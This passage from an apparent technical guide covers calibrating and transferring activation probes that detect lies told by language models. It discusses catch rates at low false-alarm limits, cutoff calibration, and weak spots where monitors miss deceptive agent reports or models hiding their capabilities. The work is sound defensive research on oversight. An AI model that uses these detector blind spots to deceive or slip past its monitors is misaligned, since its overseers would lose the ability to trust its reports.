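The transferred probe catches less than half as many lies. The gap widens as the limit on false alarms gets stricter.

| AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 84% | 63% | 33% |
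| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |

Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Among 100,000 answers that include 100 lies, either probe raises about 1,000 false alarms. The better probe catches 63 of the lies, so about 1 in 17 of its alarms is correct. The transferred probe catches 30, so about 1 in 34 is correct.

A probe's catch rate can be lower than the bell-curve formula predicts. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports of AI agents that handle everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The probe reads the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processes records of Gemini's work. Its AUROC was 0.979, for which the formula predicts a catch rate of 71% at 1% false alarms, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive records, or 19%. At 2% false alarms it caught 57%, and at 5% it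 caught all of them. The comparison is rough because false alarms are counted per turn and catches per record, but it shows how much a small change in the cutoff can affect the catch rate.

Updating a model can have a similar effect. Duan found that after updates, the median AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, while the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. That share fell more than the AUROC for three of the four properties tested.

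### Setting the cutoff

The old cutoff is unreliable for mapped and copied probes alike, but resetting it requires only honest text.

The procedure is to collect ordinary replies from the target, score them, and set the cutoff at the score that 1% of them exceed. Each score should cover the same unit of text that can trigger an alarm. If the monitor checks every reply in a conversation and raises an alarm when any reply crosses the cutoff, the calibration should use the highest score in each conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly uses the highest score in each negative example.

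A small sample makes the false-alarm rate very uncertain. With 200 honest replies and the cutoff at the second-highest score, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 10,000 replies and the cutoff at the hundredth-highest score, it should be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Setting the cutoff at roughly the 84th-highest of those 10,000 scores gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. With fewer than 299 replies, even a cutoff at the highest score doesn't give that confidence.

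These calculations assume that the calibration text resembles the text the detector will be used on. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set a jailbreak detector's cutoff for 5% false alarms on curated harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Calibrating on the same number of real prompts gave a lower rate, so sample size wasn't the main problem. A lie detector calibrated on trivia questions could fail in the same way on long, messy conversations.

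It isn't necessary to check every calibration text for honesty, as long as lies are rare. But if the few lies score high, they will push the cutoff up, and the detector will raise fewer false alarms than intended and miss more lies.

### What honest text can't show

Honest text is enough to set a detector's false-alarm rate, but not to measure how many lies it catches. Two probes could give identical scores to every honest reply while one catches 63% of lies and the other none. The second might have the wrong sign, as Nyoma's transferred probe did in Phi-3 after padding. A map that fits ordinary text well doesn't rule out either failure.

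Only labeled lies from the target model can show whether a transferred probe works there, but a small number is enough to reveal a bad failure. Out of 25 lies, a probe that catches 63% should flag about 16 and one that catches 30% about 7 or 8, so 25 are usually enough to tell the two apart. Measuring the rate precisely takes more lies. If the true rate is 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 lies and 6 with 200.

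The result applies only to the kinds of lie in the test. If all 25 are lies about geography that the model was instructed to tell, the test doesn't measure how often the detector catches a model hiding what it can do.

### A decision procedure

Start by checking whether the two models share ancestry, then count the lies you can label in the new model.

1. **Same lineage.** Copy the probe, reset the cutoff, and test it on a few dozen lies from the new model. If it has become noticeably worse, run both versions on the same unlabeled texts and fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan repaired all 111 degraded probes this way. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but probes for personal information, the most fragile kind, returned to almost exactly their original AUROC. None of the probes detected lies, so test again after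 the repair and retrain if it fails.

2. **Unrelated model, few labels.** With fewer than about 100 labeled lies from the new model, first see whether the old training texts are available and still correctly labeled for it. If they are, train a new probe on them. If not, move the old probe with a linear map fitted on at least 10,000 texts like those it will monitor. Keep all the new lies for testing. If the probe doesn't clearly beat a detector that only reads the text, use the text detector. If it does, use it to choose answers for closer review, because it will probably miss most lies at a low false-alarm rate.

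3. **Unrelated model, many labels.** With several hundred lies of different kinds, train a new probe and keep at least one kind of lie out of the training data for the test. Start with a linear probe. In Wu and Wei's truth experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, the probe that reads every layer became better only above about 9,100 labels. If the old probe is easy to map, run it on the same test, and keep it if it catches more of the new kind of lie.
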